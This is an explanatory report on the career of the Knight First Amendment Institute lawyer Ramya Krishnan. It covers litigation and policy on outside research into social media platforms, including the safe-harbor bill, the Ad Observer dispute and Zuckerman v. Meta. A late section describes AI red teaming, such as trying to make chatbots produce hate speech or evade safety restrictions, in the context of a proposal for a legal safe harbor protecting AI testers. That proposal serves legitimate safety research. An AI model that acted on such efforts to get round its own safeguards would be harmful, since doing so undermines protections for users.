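# Ramya Krishnan: legal career at the Knight First Amendment Institute

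## Legal training, earlier posts and the move to the Knight Institute

Ramya Krishnan is an Australian-trained lawyer and a senior staff attorney at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which works on freedom of speech and the press through litigation, research and policy advocacy. She is also a lecturer in law at Columbia Law School. Much of her work consists of suing the US government over limits on speech. Some of it concerns social media companies, particularly the outsiders who study how those companies' products affect people.

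Outside researchers who study a platform often need to scrape it (collect its data automatically) or open temporary accounts for testing. When the Knight Institute took up the matter in 2018, Facebook's terms of service forbade both. A researcher who broke the terms risked losing the account and being sued for breach of contract. They also risked liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, which Facebook, federal prosecutors and some courts had read to cover breaches of a site's terms.

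Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, faced the same problem when he planned a study of Facebook that relied on a browser extension. As Zuckerman (2024) wrote in *Zuckerman vs. Meta Platforms*, the Institute's lawyers, "primarily Ramya Krishnan and Alex Abdo", asked a federal court to declare in advance that the study would not break laws like the CFAA. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms*, the court dismissed the case without prejudice in November 2024, so he can sue again.

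### Sydney and the Australian government

Krishnan earned a B.A. and an LL.B., the standard Australian law degree, with first-class honours at the University of Sydney, where she was an editor of the *Sydney Law Review*. In 2013 and 2014 she clerked for Robert Beech-Jones, then a judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, a state court. He now sits on the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. These details come from *Ramya Krishnan*, her current staff biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

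She also worked at the Attorney-General's Department, the Australian government's legal department, where she litigated constitutional and administrative law cases on the government's behalf. (Administrative law deals with whether officials have acted within their powers.) Columbia Law School's *Ramya Krishnan* describes several of these cases as "high-profile" and says some went to the High Court. None of her published biographies names a case, so the extent of her role is unknown. In the United States, by contrast, she has mostly sued the government.

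### Columbia and the new Institute

Krishnan moved to New York for an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Columbia Law School, where she was a Raymond J. Baer Scholar. According to her contributor biography at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), she interned during that period at the ACLU's Women's Rights Project and at the Knight Institute, and was a research assistant to Amal Clooney, the human rights lawyer, who was teaching at Columbia. The biographies do not date the degree, but she must have interned at the Institute between its founding in 2016 and August 2018, by which time she was on its staff. After the internship, she became the Institute's first legal fellow.

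Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, a funder of journalism, set up the Institute with a $60 million operating endowment. In Columbia University's *Knight Institute at Columbia Works to Protect Free Speech* (2017), Lee Bollinger, then the university's president, explained that news organisations had once fought and won the cases that defined free expression, but that such cases were very expensive and fewer publishers could now pay for them. The Knight Foundation had also surveyed 66 leading editors, of whom 88 percent agreed that the digital age had left many legal questions about free expression unsettled. Editors have an interest in someone else paying for press litigation, but they would also know whether their own papers could still afford it.

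The Institute later received money from across the US political spectrum. A Democracy Fund press release lists the Open Society Foundation among its supporters and announces $3.25 million over five years from the Charles Koch Foundation towards a litigation endowment.

### How the Institute works

The Knight First Amendment Institute works mainly through test cases, lawsuits that lawyers take on because the ruling could settle a question for many people besides the client. According to the Institute's *Litigation*, it looks for cases that could establish new legal principles, change how powerful actors behave or draw public attention to a structural threat to free expression. It favours hard cases about new technology and cases to which its research programme can contribute.

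US courts hear lawsuits only from parties with a real stake in the dispute, so the Institute usually needs a client. In March 2026, for instance, it and the group Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members study online platforms. They challenged an immigration policy that exposed noncitizen researchers and online-safety workers to visa denials and deportation over their work. The judge suspended the policy in July, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

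The Institute can file an amicus brief, a written argument meant to inform the judges, in a case to which it is not a party. It did so when X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over research that X said had violated its terms of service. The Institute also requests government records under the Freedom of Information Act and sues in its own name if an agency refuses.

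Some of the Institute's work takes place outside court. In 2018 it wrote to Facebook asking for a safe harbor, a rule that would shield public-interest research from liability if the research met certain conditions. The Institute and Facebook negotiated into the following year. In January 2022 the Institute published a white paper with draft wording for a law that would do the same, and a group of senators put that wording into a bill. In 2017 Columbia listed the new organisation's fields as litigation, research and public education. By September 2026, the Institute's *Vanita Gupta and Karen Kaiser Join Knight Institute Board* also listed "policy advocacy", which describes Krishnan's work on the safe harbor.

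Legal fellows take part in nearly all of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Legal Fellow*, a job notice, describes one- or two-year posts starting in 2027 for recent law graduates, who will research and draft court papers, interview possible clients and witnesses, write op-eds and white papers, and help decide which issues the Institute should pursue. Krishnan's terms may have differed, and she arrived with more experience than a recent graduate normally has.

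### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts have extended the ban to the rest of the federal government and to the states, but not to private companies. A user therefore has no First Amendment claim against Facebook for deleting a post, closing an account or writing a contract that forbids scraping.

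The Institute's best-known early case depended on this distinction. In 2017 it sued President Trump for blocking critics on Twitter. The Institute argued that the Constitution barred Trump from blocking them because he was using the account to conduct government business, although Twitter itself could have blocked the same people without raising any constitutional question. A federal appeals court agreed in 2019. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2021, after Trump had left office and the dispute had become moot, so the ruling is no longer precedent.

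The distinction also explains why the Institute's work on platforms takes varied forms. In its 2018 statement on Facebook, the Institute treated the company's terms of service as a problem of public policy. It made a constitutional argument only about the CFAA, contending that the First Amendment does not allow the law's civil and criminal penalties to fall on public-interest journalism and research. No court had adopted that position. A lawyer who cannot use the First Amendment against Facebook's contract has to persuade the company to change it, ask Congress to override it, or find a statute that helps. Zuckerman's suit took the last route, relying on Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what their users post and, in a separate clause, protects tools for filtering content.

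Companies have First Amendment rights, and they use them to challenge laws on privacy and disclosure. Krishnan, a free-speech lawyer, has written amicus briefs defending such laws.

Her cases against the government often involve a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, either by a direct order or by a rule that the speaker must get approval first. Most other limits on speech punish the speaker afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because the public never hears the suppressed speech and so cannot judge whether the government had good reason to suppress it. An approval rule can also silence people without refusing anyone, if long waits or vague standards make them give up. One example is prepublication review, which requires former intelligence and military staff to submit their writing to the government before they publish it. The Institute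 contends that a Justice Department policy on what immigration judges may say in public is another.

### From legal fellow to senior staff attorney

The Institute has not published the dates of Krishnan's promotions, but her job titles in its dated press statements narrow them down.

Krishnan was a legal fellow in August 2018. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2020) dates the letter to Facebook to 6 August 2018. In the statement announcing it the next day, Krishnan argued that Facebook could protect its users' privacy without obstructing research, and pointed out that journalists and researchers are often the ones who alert the public to privacy risks.

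By October 2020 Krishnan was a staff attorney. The Knight First Amendment Institute used that title for her when it represented Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, two New York University researchers whom Facebook had told to stop using a tool for studying political advertisements. She may have been promoted much earlier. On 2 April 2019 the ACLU published her article on prepublication review, and the attached biography lists her as a staff attorney, but the biography is undated and could have been updated later.

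She still held the post on 21 December 2022, when she commented on the senators' safe-harbor bill. Her statement appears in *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's dated feed of announcements on the subject. Newsday (2024) called her a senior staff attorney in a story on the Zuckerman suit that first ran on 1 May 2024, so her second promotion came between those dates.

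It is less clear when she began teaching. Columbia Law School's page lists her as a lecturer in law but still gives her title at the Institute as staff attorney, which suggests that she began teaching before her second promotion. The page does not name a course.

Just Security's *Ramya Krishnan*, an author page on a national security law site, lists three of her articles from 2020 on prepublication review and related matters. She co-wrote two of them with Meenakshi Krishnan, a lawyer and Yale graduate who held a legal fellowship at the Institute in 2019 and 2020, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Meenakshi Krishnan*.

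### How the description of her work changed

Columbia Law School describes Krishnan's field as "government transparency, protest, privacy, and social media". The Institute's current biography lists "protest and dissent, public employee speech, and the digital public sphere". Another contributor page, Lawfare's *Ramya Krishnan*, gives her senior title alongside the older list, so the wording did not change when she took that title.

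Krishnan's work has changed less than the two lists of fields suggest. Public employee speech is a new label, but she was already working on it in April 2019, when the Institute and the ACLU filed their suit against prepublication review, now listed as *Edgar v. Haines*. Privacy is no longer listed as a field, but the current biography still mentions her briefs in defence of privacy laws, and now mentions transparency laws too.

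Her role in the safe-harbor campaign grew. She "helped steer" an effort aimed at Facebook, according to the law school's older account, but led the effort, which was aimed at Congress, according to the Institute's current one. The first case listed in the current biography, a challenge to the Trump administration's policy of deporting noncitizen students and faculty who take part in pro-Palestinian advocacy, is absent from the older account.

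No published source records why Krishnan took up technology, and nothing in her known Australian work, her internship at the Women's Rights Project or her research for Clooney explains it. She did not turn to it late in her time at the Institute, since her first assignment there, in August 2018 while she was still a fellow, concerned Facebook. The prepublication review case followed in April 2019. The Institute filed the immigration judges' suit, which she leads, in July 2020, and three months later she was speaking publicly for the New York University researchers. She worked on the safe-harbor bill in 2022 and the Zuckerman case in 2024. The judges' suit is still going, and the judges' association petitioned the Supreme Court on 17 November 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*.

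Krishnan was the first fellow at the Institute, then a small organisation, and her work probably followed its agenda. Columbia's 2017 article lists the young Institute's priorities as surveillance, the rights of protesters and dissenters, free speech on social media, and government transparency. Krishnan's biographies listed nearly the same specialisms for years afterwards.

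## Legal protection for research on platforms, and its adoption by AI researchers

Social media platforms show each user something different, so outsiders who want to know how a platform treats people must find out what many users see. Researchers scrape public posts, ask volunteers to share what appears on their screens, or open test accounts that differ in chosen ways. TheirTube, a Mozilla-funded project, uses six accounts with different political leanings to show how YouTube's recommendations vary. The campaign that Krishnan joined in 2018 sought legal protection for such work.

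### How a study becomes a legal risk

Facebook's terms of service ruled out test accounts by requiring users to go by their everyday names and keep only one account each. The terms also banned helping others scrape the site or open test accounts, and purported to bind people who had already left Facebook.

If a researcher breaks a platform's terms, the platform can close the researcher's account without going to court. The risks of a contract suit and of liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) depend on how courts read the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute examined both risks in its January 2022 white paper, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, which Krishnan wrote with Alex Abdo and three others.

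The CFAA penalises anyone who intentionally obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase. A police officer had searched a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and a person who goes through a raised gate for a forbidden reason does not break this law.

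By that logic, a researcher may scrape posts that any logged-in user can see, but the Court did not go that far. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts can too. A platform might therefore reword "you may not collect data automatically" as "you may not enter if you collect data automatically", and argue that the gate is down. The ruling also did not settle what happens when a researcher gets past a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop automated visitors), opens an account under a false name, or continues after the platform has expressly withdrawn permission.

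The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in 2022. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that drew on the white paper, quotes the department's new policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". The department also told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a public website's terms. But the policy governs only federal prosecutors, a later administration can withdraw it, and companies can still sue.

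Neither change affected contract law. Users accept a platform's terms with a click and cannot negotiate them, and a platform can sue for breach however courts interpret the CFAA. The white paper says a court might refuse, on public-policy grounds, to enforce such terms against public-interest research, but few researchers can afford to test this in court. X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows that the threat is real. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, some researchers and journalists had weakened their studies to stay within the terms, and others had abandoned important projects. The Institute gives no figures, which would be hard to collect for studies that never took place.

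### The campaign aimed at Facebook

The Institute first asked Facebook to solve the problem voluntarily, writing on 6 August 2018 on behalf of five people. The Institute's *Facebook’s terms of service obstruct investigations of Facebook’s platform* lists them as Kate Conger of the *New York Times*, Kashmir Hill of Gizmodo Media Group, the documentary maker Cameron Hickey, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Aviv Ovadya, a former chief technologist at a University of Michigan centre on social media.

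Hill's work supports the point Krishnan made when the Institute announced the letter, that outside investigators often alert the public to privacy risks. Gizmodo had built a tool that let people track the friends Facebook recommended to them. Its journalists learned that Facebook was recommending sex workers to their own clients, even though the workers had carefully kept their real and professional identities separate. Facebook responded with a letter in which it said the tool broke its terms and demanded that Gizmodo stop using it.

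Mathew Ingram set out the main objections in CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook’s rules?* (2018), published the day after the Institute wrote. Fake accounts and bulk data collection had just caused Facebook two scandals, over a Russian "troll farm" and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Choosing who deserved an exemption would also mean Facebook deciding who counted as a journalist. Jameel Jaffer, the Institute's executive director, replied that Facebook would judge only a project's purpose and safeguards, though this would still have left the company judging research about itself. He admitted that the approach carried risks, but preferred it to a complete ban.

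Facebook conceded that its rules "sometimes get in the way of this work", but said researchers could get the data they needed through other channels. More than 200 researchers replied in an open letter of 12 June 2019 that "this is mainly not true". One of them, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research* (2019) that Facebook is so personalised that researchers cannot study many parts of it rigorously without automated collection, large numbers of volunteers or test accounts.

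Later events mostly supported the researchers. Social Science One, Facebook's best-known partnership with academics, took almost two years to deliver its first data, and in 2021 Facebook acknowledged major errors in the data. It had already rejected the safe harbor, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

### Ad Observer

Volunteers installed Ad Observer, a browser extension from Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University. It copied the political ads that Facebook showed them, along with limited information about how the advertisers had chosen their audience. Facebook's public Ad Library left out that targeting information, and Edelson and McCoy found that the library also missed tens of thousands of political ads.

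On 16 October 2020, about two weeks before the presidential election, Facebook ordered the researchers to stop using the extension by 30 November. Krishnan said that researchers should not have to rely on the data Facebook chose to release. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's statement, she described the company's tools as "defined by Facebook's interests—not the public's".

The researchers kept the extension running. On 3 August 2021, Facebook closed their accounts, hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. They lost access to the Ad Library's data and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for measuring how users engage with posts. Edelson told the Knight First Amendment Institute that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who obtained data through the project also lost access.

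Facebook defended itself on privacy grounds. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Clark (2021) wrote for the company that Facebook had warned the researchers before they launched the extension, and that the extension collected data about users who had never consented. McCoy replied that these "users" were advertisers, who had agreed to make their ads public. *Letter to Facebook re NYU Ad Observatory* (Office of Senator Warner, 2021) cites independent researchers who had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the ad.

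Clark also pointed out that Facebook had offered the researchers more comprehensive targeting data, which they had declined. But those data covered only August to early November 2020, so they could not have shown which ads people saw just before the attack on the Capitol.

Clark added that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Within two days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, objected in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, called it "inaccurate" to suggest that the order had required the closures, and noted that Facebook had since admitted as much. Levine explained that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

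According to the news report *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research*, a Facebook spokesman had already given a narrower explanation, saying that the order required Facebook to have privacy rules and that the researchers had broken them. Levine's letter therefore established that Facebook had a choice, but it did not give Edelson and McCoy a right to their accounts.

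### What the safe harbor would protect

The white paper proposed that Congress create the exception Facebook had refused to make. On a panel the day it was published, Krishnan accused companies like Facebook of using their terms "as a cudgel against public interest research" (Glenn, 2022, *Institute Staff Attorney Warns of Legal Obstacles to Public Interest Research*).

The draft bill that the Knight First Amendment Institute attached to the paper protects projects regardless of who carries them out, so a student or a blogger could rely on it as readily as a professor. The paper gives several reasons for this. People without credentials do much useful research, "journalist" is hard to define, and a narrow definition might itself violate the First Amendment. The paper also opposes letting platforms or the government decide who qualifies.

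The FTC would have 180 days to write detailed rules, but the draft fixes the main conditions:

- **Methods:** automated collection, data that users volunteer, and research accounts.
- **Information:** whatever is publicly available (even if a reader must log in to see it), details of advertisements, and anything else the FTC decides researchers can collect without unduly burdening privacy.
- **Purpose:** informing the general public about matters of public concern, with no other use of the data.
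- **Privacy and security:** reasonable measures against theft and accidental disclosure, and limits on publishing data that would readily identify a user without consent, unless the user is a public official or public figure. No data may go to a government body.
- **Effect on the platform:** reasonable measures to avoid misleading users with research accounts, and no material burden on the site's operation.

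A project that meets these conditions is immune from civil and criminal liability for collecting the information. This immunity covers breach of contract, the CFAA and similar state laws.

Suppose a sociologist wants to know whether a platform shows more ads for high-interest loans to young adults than to older people. She opens twenty test accounts that differ only in age and runs a script to record the ads each one receives. She also asks 300 volunteers to install a browser extension that records the ads they see. The protection would cover all of these methods, as well as the ads, the advertisers' names and the platform's explanations of why a user saw an ad. If the extension also copied posts that the volunteers' friends had restricted to a private circle, the protection would not cover those posts unless the FTC had allowed it.

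The researcher has to publish her findings for the public's benefit, and would lose legal protection if she sold the data to a lender or gave it to the police. She must store the data securely and keep the volunteers' names out of her article unless they agree to appear. Her test accounts should probably not send friend requests, since real users might mistake the accounts for real people. The script must not strain the site, and she must close the accounts once she no longer needs them.

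If the platform sued, the researcher would have to show a court that she had met the conditions. If she succeeded, the contract and CFAA claims would both fail, even if her script had got past a technical barrier. But the platform could still put up new barriers, and nothing in the draft would stop it from closing her accounts, as Facebook closed Edelson's and McCoy's. The safe harbor would have removed the threat of a lawsuit against them without restoring their access.

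### The privacy objection

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is the obvious argument against legal protection for research on platforms. The company had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz, so protecting "research" could seem to invite a repeat. The white paper accepts that platforms have good reasons to ban automated collection in general, and a duty to protect users from people who would exploit their data.

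They reply that the law can separate good uses from bad by setting conditions, as it does in medicine. US health-privacy law lets researchers use very sensitive records, mostly with patients' consent but sometimes without it. Under the safe harbor, anyone who collected data for a political consultancy would fail the purpose test, even if they had at first claimed to be doing research. Platforms could still sue that person and block commercial scrapers.

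These safeguards mostly work after data has been misused. A court can deny protection to the person who misused it, but cannot get the data back. A lawsuit over terms of service cannot do so either, so the safe harbor gives up little here. A harder case is an honest researcher whose files a hacker steals, because the research has then created a new risk. For that case, the draft relies on security rules the FTC would write, and on yearly reports in which the largest platforms would have to assess whether the rules were working.

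### The proposal in Congress

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar put the Institute's safe harbor wording, nearly verbatim, into a discussion draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021. Most of the bill would instead require platforms to supply data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, and to publish information about advertisements and widely seen posts. The safe harbor complements these duties because researchers who collect their own data can check what a platform discloses.

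The senators, joined by Bill Cassidy, formally introduced the bill on 21 December 2022, days before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. They reintroduced it in 2023 as U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023), which contains the safe harbor in section 8. That version did not become law either. Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version, U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on 1 December 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Senator David McCormick joined them in January 2026. As of August 2026, PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, listed no recorded votes on it.

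Krishnan commented for the Institute on the 2022 bill. The Institute's policy director, Nadine Farid Johnson, commented for it on the new one in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

In 2025, Coons also drafted an amendment to add a safe harbor to a bill against child sexual exploitation. Its text, the U.S. Senate's *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms*, is narrower than the Institute's draft in that it bars only claims by platforms and their owners, so a user whose data a researcher had mishandled could still sue. It states that research within its conditions is not unauthorised access, the question *Van Buren* left open. It also stops the government from forcing researchers to hand over what they have collected about individuals. The 2022 draft had withheld protection if data reached a government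 body, but did not say whether this applied when a court had ordered the researcher to provide the data.

Without a statute, researchers have had to look for protection in existing law, as Zuckerman did in 2024. They also have fewer other options now that Meta, Reddit and X have withdrawn data tools that were once widely available, according to Tech Policy Press' *Seeing the Digital Sphere*.

### From platforms to AI models

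By March 2024, researchers who tested AI systems were describing much the same problem. Many of them do "red teaming", attacking a system as an adversary might to find its flaws, for example by trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech or get round its safety restrictions. The major AI companies' terms prohibited much of this, whatever the tester's motive.

Longpre and 22 other researchers cited the white paper and proposed a similar protection for AI testing. Krishnan was not part of the group, but it included Narayanan, one of the five people behind the 2018 letter, who had also spent a year at the Knight First Amendment Institute as a visiting scientist. The Institute published a summary of the proposal written by eight of the 23 researchers.

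They argued that AI companies have even more control over outside research than social media companies do. A researcher can read many social media posts without anyone's help, but needs an account to use most leading AI models, and nobody else sees the model's answers. Losing the account can end the research. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney's image generator after reporting that it produced what he considered plagiarism.

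The group withheld details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. Its evidence that fear was distorting research came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledged that this left out people whom the risk had deterred from starting research.

They asked companies for two commitments. One was a *legal safe harbor*, under which a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and waive claims under a copyright law that forbids bypassing digital locks. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days.

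Under a *technical safe harbor*, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. This protection is missing from the Institute's draft bill, which would have left Edelson and McCoy without their accounts.

The legal protection is weaker, however, because it depends on each company's consent. A statute would bind every platform and let courts decide who met its conditions, while a company can decline to make a promise or change its policy later. A company also cannot promise immunity from prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments deal with criminal liability. Because their proposal relies on consent, it is closer to the request that Facebook rejected than to the bill the Institute later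 wrote. Its advantage is that companies can act without waiting for Congress.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere already allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks on its system, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only conventional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, and reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The proposal gave the highest priority to removing that discretion.

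These policies date from March 2024. It is unclear how many companies had adopted either commitment in full by 2026. OpenAI's change is the only one the authors attribute to their proposal.

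## Users' control of their feeds, and laws on privacy and disclosure

While the safe harbor stalled in Congress, Krishnan and her colleagues turned to an existing law, Section 230, which is best known for protecting platforms. In the suit they filed for Ethan Zuckerman on 1 May 2024, they argued that it also protected him from a platform.

### Unfollow Everything

Facebook builds each user's feed from the friends, groups and pages the user follows. It predicts how interesting each post will be, ranks the posts accordingly, and mixes in advertisements and recommendations. A user who unfollows a friend stops seeing that friend's posts in the feed, but the two remain friends and can still exchange messages and visit each other's profiles. Unfollowing everything leaves the feed almost empty, but Facebook makes users unfollow each friend, group and page individually.

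Louis Barclay, a programmer in Britain, spent days in 2020 unfollowing everything in his Facebook feed by hand, then wrote a free browser extension, Unfollow Everything, to automate the process. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Complaint* (2024), thousands of people downloaded it, and academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland set up a study comparing its users with people who had kept their feeds. In July 2021 Facebook's lawyers ordered Barclay to take the tool down, told him that the company had permanently disabled his accounts, and demanded that he never again build a tool that interacted with its products. He took it down. The lawyers then said he could ask for his accounts back if he signed an agreement under which any breach would cost him at least $30,000, but he declined.

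Zuckerman's version, Unfollow Everything 2.0, would also keep an encrypted list on the user's computer so that the user could restore the old feed. Joining his study would be optional. For participants, the tool would turn the feed off and on in alternate weeks and record their time on Facebook and the number of accounts whose posts they saw. Zuckerman expected people without a feed to spend less time on the site, feel more in control, be no less satisfied, and see posts from fewer friends.

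The Swiss study compared people who had chosen to empty their feeds with people who had not, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Zuckerman would compare each participant's weeks with and without a feed, which avoids that problem. But people who volunteer for such a tool probably like their feeds less than most users do, so his results might not apply to everyone.

### The lesser-known part of Section 230

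Zuckerman relied on Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects those who give others "the technical means to restrict access" to material that is obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". The better-known immunity for platforms is in subsection (c)(1).

The second clause began as a 1995 House proposal by Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described the clause's history in its *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which two other civil-liberties groups joined. The Senate wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to children online, while Cox and Wyden wanted parents to have filtering software. Congress enacted both approaches in 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down the Senate's restrictions the next year. The surviving law declares a policy of encouraging technology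 that will "maximize user control" over the information people receive.

Krishnan and her co-counsel built their argument from the statute's wording:

- **Provider:** the law protects providers of an "interactive computer service", and its definition takes in people who supply software to "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content". Zuckerman would supply such software.
- **Restricting access:** unfollowing an account removes its posts from the feed.
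- **Objectionable material:** the law leaves this judgment to the provider or the user, and some users object to the feed itself or to the order in which Facebook arranges it.

They had a helpful precedent from 2009, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used the clause to protect the antivirus company Kaspersky from a lawsuit by Zango, whose software Kaspersky's product had blocked. The word "objectionable" was still a difficulty for Zuckerman, because the statute's examples are obscenity, violence and harassment, and people who unfollow a relative usually have no such complaint about the relative's posts.

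The lawyers made other arguments in case the court rejected the one based on Section 230. They contended that users, not Zuckerman, would operate the tool, so he would not break Facebook's terms or gain unauthorised access to its computers. They also argued that any term forbidding the tool would be void because it conflicted with public policy favouring user control.

When the suit began, Krishnan accepted that companies may design their products as they wish, but she told the Knight First Amendment Institute, "Users don't have to accept Facebook as it's given to them."

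### Meta's answer

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly because the tool did not exist. It also disputed the Section 230 argument, in passages reproduced in Techdirt's *Meta Tells Court Section 230 Shouldn’t Empower Users And Third Party Apps* (2024). Meta said the clause could not release Zuckerman from his contract with the company, that he was unlikely to count as a provider, and that his tool would restrict the "availability" of posts rather than access to them. The last point is presumably that a user could still find an unfollowed friend's posts on the friend's profile.

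Techdirt, a technology blog that strongly opposed Meta's position, replied that the law protects any "provider or user" and that Zuckerman was plainly a user. But the original complaint had relied only on "provider". On the contract, EFF argued that Congress could not have meant to let a company cancel the immunity by rewriting its terms of service.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, asked a more practical question, which was what a victory would achieve if Facebook could still block the tool by technical means. The safe harbor proposal has the same weakness. Goldman also called the suit an attempt to turn a shield against liability into a "sword" that would in effect give outside apps a right of access to Facebook. That overstates Zuckerman's request, which was for immunity from Meta's legal claims and an order barring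 Meta from bringing them.

Goldman was also puzzled that Zuckerman had combined a tool for users with a research project, since less careful researchers could make the same legal argument. Zuckerman's tool would send him only totals, under random identifiers, but a ruling based on Section 230 might not have required anyone else to take such care.

### A ruling on timing alone

Krishnan argued against dismissal on 7 November 2024. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled for Meta from the bench and issued a written order on 22 November. Corley held that the dispute was not "ripe", meaning it had not yet taken a definite enough form for a federal court to decide.

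Zuckerman had written only "pseudocode", a detailed outline that programmers turn into working code, and expected his engineers to finish the tool within six weeks of a favourable ruling. He argued that the missing code did not matter because the dispute concerned what the tool would do. Corley (2024), in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, answered that the finished tool's interaction with Facebook was uncertain, and that the dispute "must be about this tool, not a tool". She added that Meta had never contacted Zuckerman about his plans, and that its threats against people unconnected with him did not show that it would sue him. She would have used her discretion to decline the case even if it had been ripe.

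Krishnan told the Knight First Amendment Institute that she and her colleagues were disappointed that the court thought Zuckerman "needs to code the tool" first. Coding it might not be enough under the written order, because Corley also relied on the lack of contact with Meta.

Corley noted that Zuckerman had identified no law that would stop him from writing the code. He could therefore build the tool, show it to Meta and return to court if the company threatened him, all before releasing it, though he would have to pay for the work without knowing whether he could ever use it. Techdirt's *Judge To Zuckerman* is probably too bleak in saying that the ruling left him no way forward except to risk a lawsuit from one of the world's largest companies.

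Corley never decided whether Section 230 protects Unfollow Everything 2.0. She dismissed the case without prejudice, but the Knight First Amendment Institute lists it as concluded and reports no appeal or new suit. In October, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook had since given users another control, which lets them add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. Facebook still decides how that control works and whether to keep it.

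### Maine's privacy law

Zuckerman relied on an old statute that favoured users. In amicus briefs, Krishnan has also defended newer laws against companies' First Amendment challenges. Her biography does not identify these briefs, but her name is on at least two, one about a privacy law in Maine and one about social media laws in Florida and Texas.

The result of such a challenge often depends on how strictly the court reviews the law. Courts uphold most business regulation if the legislature had a rational basis for it. If a law restricts speech, they may apply "heightened scrutiny", which has two levels. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny requires a law closely tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it.

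Maine's law, passed in 2019, requires internet service providers to get customers' consent before using or selling their personal information, including their browsing history and precise location. Providers may not refuse service to customers who withhold consent, or charge them more. According to MediaPost's *Maine Broadband Privacy Law Doesn't Violate First Amendment, Free Speech Advocates Say*, the law largely recreated federal rules that Congress had revoked in 2017. Four industry groups sued, claiming among other things that the law violated providers' First Amendment rights by restricting their use of information.

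Krishnan was lead counsel on the Institute's brief of 1 June 2020, in which she and her colleagues argued that an exchange of data is not automatically speech (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2020). A person who leaves a laptop at a repair shop hands over everything on its hard drive but is not telling the shop anything. Similarly, people give their internet provider the addresses of websites because it cannot connect them otherwise.

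The brief uses an activity's "social meaning" to separate speech from other exchanges. Relevant questions include whether people use the activity as a medium of expression, whether someone intends to convey a message that others will understand, and whether one side has to rely on the other, as a client relies on a lawyer. Krishnan illustrated the distinction in an interview in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACA Connects v. Frey*. Courts review a ban on cigarette advertisements under the First Amendment because it restricts speech. They generally would not review a ban on selling cigarettes to children that way, even though it also limits whom manufacturers can usefully target.

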